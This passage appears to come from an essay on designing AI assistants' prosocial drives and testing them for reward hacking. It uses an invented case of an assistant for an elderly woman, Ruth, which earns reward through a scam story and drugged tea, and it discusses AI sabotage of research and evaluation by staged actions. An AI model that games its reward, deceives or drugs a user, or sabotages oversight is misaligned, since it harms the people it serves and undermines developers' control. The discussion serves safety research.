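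No experiment supports this yet. The main evidence is Byrnes's account of becoming scrupulous about honesty, and Byrnes is still unsure about part of the mechanism. The step from understanding things to sharing them honestly most needs support, because a successful fraudster also dislikes being confused but is happy to leave other people confused. Honesty would not prevent paternalism either. Williamson's humanoids, for example, told people exactly what they were doing. But Byrnes has in mind an AI that advises people on the dangers of more powerful AI rather than one that looks after them, and honesty comes closer to being enough for that job.

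Any such AI would also face a dilemma that Byrnes hasn't solved. If programmers keep training its sense of good and bad on new examples, it may eventually reach situations that they label wrongly, and learn to exploit the errors. If they stop, the old lessons may lose their meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes expects the whole plan to fail but considers the alternatives worse.

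### Giving an AI limited prosocial drives

Designers could also keep the drives small instead of balancing powerful ones. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* proposes that AI systems should sometimes help people without being asked, as a delivery driver might knock on the door of an elderly resident whose post has been piling up. Under this proposal, though, AI systems shouldn't pursue the good of society as a goal in everything they do.

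Forethought would build into AI virtues and simple rules, such as pointing out large risks, and many of these would apply only in particular situations. These drives would rank below commitments not to deceive people or break the law. Developers would also train them less over long tasks, and might put them in written instructions that anyone could read.

Ruth's assistant could then be an ordinary helper with one extra rule to speak up when she is about to miss something important. It would mention the appeal deadline and leave the rest to her. Since it would get no reward for her smiles, it would gain nothing from the drugged tea or the scam story.

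The proposal differs most from Byrnes's in how much the AI should care about results. Byrnes wants it to care enough about people's happiness for that to make a real difference, while Forethought wants its concern for others to be too limited to justify taking control. Forethought accepts that this will lose some of the benefits, because a drive tied to particular situations may not operate in one that nobody foresaw. Such a drive could also make misconduct harder to interpret. If an AI sabotaged a research project, its developers might not know whether it was seeking power or trying to prevent harm. Forethought therefore suggests leaving these drives out of some systems that AI companies use internally, where sabotage could affect the next generation of AI.

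Forethought argues its case without experiments and underrates the difficulty of training a rule, since the training score will be a proxy too. An assistant that earns points for warning Ruth about serious risks could learn to make ordinary risks sound serious. Rules that apply in fewer situations limit this harm but don't prevent it.

### A test that an evaluator could run

These designs would be easier to compare if evaluators tested them all the same way. Such a test would first need a measure of welfare that isn't part of the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot on a reward model's scores and checked it with MindEval, a separate test of mental-health conversations. The MindEval score rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. Training on whole conversations with a simulated user gave much the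 same result. The chatbot had learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as asking several questions in one reply.

For an assistant like Ruth's, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Choose the welfare measure before training starts. It might cover whether Ruth's pension is being paid, whether she can describe her own affairs correctly, how often she sees her sister, and how well her week fits the wishes she recorded in spring. It should include Omar as well.
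2. Put the assistant's possible actions in order of how much power they give it. Use a simulation for anything dangerous.
3. Train the assistant with only the weakest actions until the reward levels off, measuring reward and welfare throughout. Then add the next action and train again.
4. Record the first point at which reward rises and welfare falls.
5. Repeat the whole sequence with the repair in place.

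The next table does this with the invented numbers for Ruth, comparing the ordinary reward with the one that holds her beliefs fixed. For each stage, it gives the best-scoring action, followed by a comma and Ruth's true welfare.

| Actions available | Ordinary reward | Beliefs held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records and phone calls | Phone call, 6 | Records, 1 |
| Also invented stories | Scam story, −3 | Records, 1 |
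| Also the medicine cabinet | Drugged tea, −9 | Drugged tea, −9 |
| Also the camera | Photograph, 0 | Photograph, 0 |

With the repair, reward and welfare diverge at the third stage instead of the second. The repair also leaves Ruth 5 units worse off at the first stage, where nothing was wrong. A company selling an assistant that can talk but has no arms might accept that loss, but the repair isn't enough for an assistant that can reach the medicine cabinet.

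The stages need to be small because behaviour can change abruptly, as it did when Metoyer raised the charge and would for the ideal Lunar Lander copilot. Good results at one stage are therefore weak evidence of good results at the next.

Evaluators should also write down in advance where they expect reward and welfare to diverge. Metoyer did this for each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses were wrong. One wrong hypothesis was that agents penalized 0.1 for using the reset would keep using it and keep failing at the task. Without a written prediction, it would have been easy to decide afterwards that the penalty had worked as expected.

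The welfare measure also becomes less reliable the more the company uses it to select assistants. If the company trains 50 assistants and sells the one with the highest welfare score, it is also selecting for errors in that score, as in best-of-n selection. It then needs a measure it hasn't used for selection to find out how Ruth is doing.
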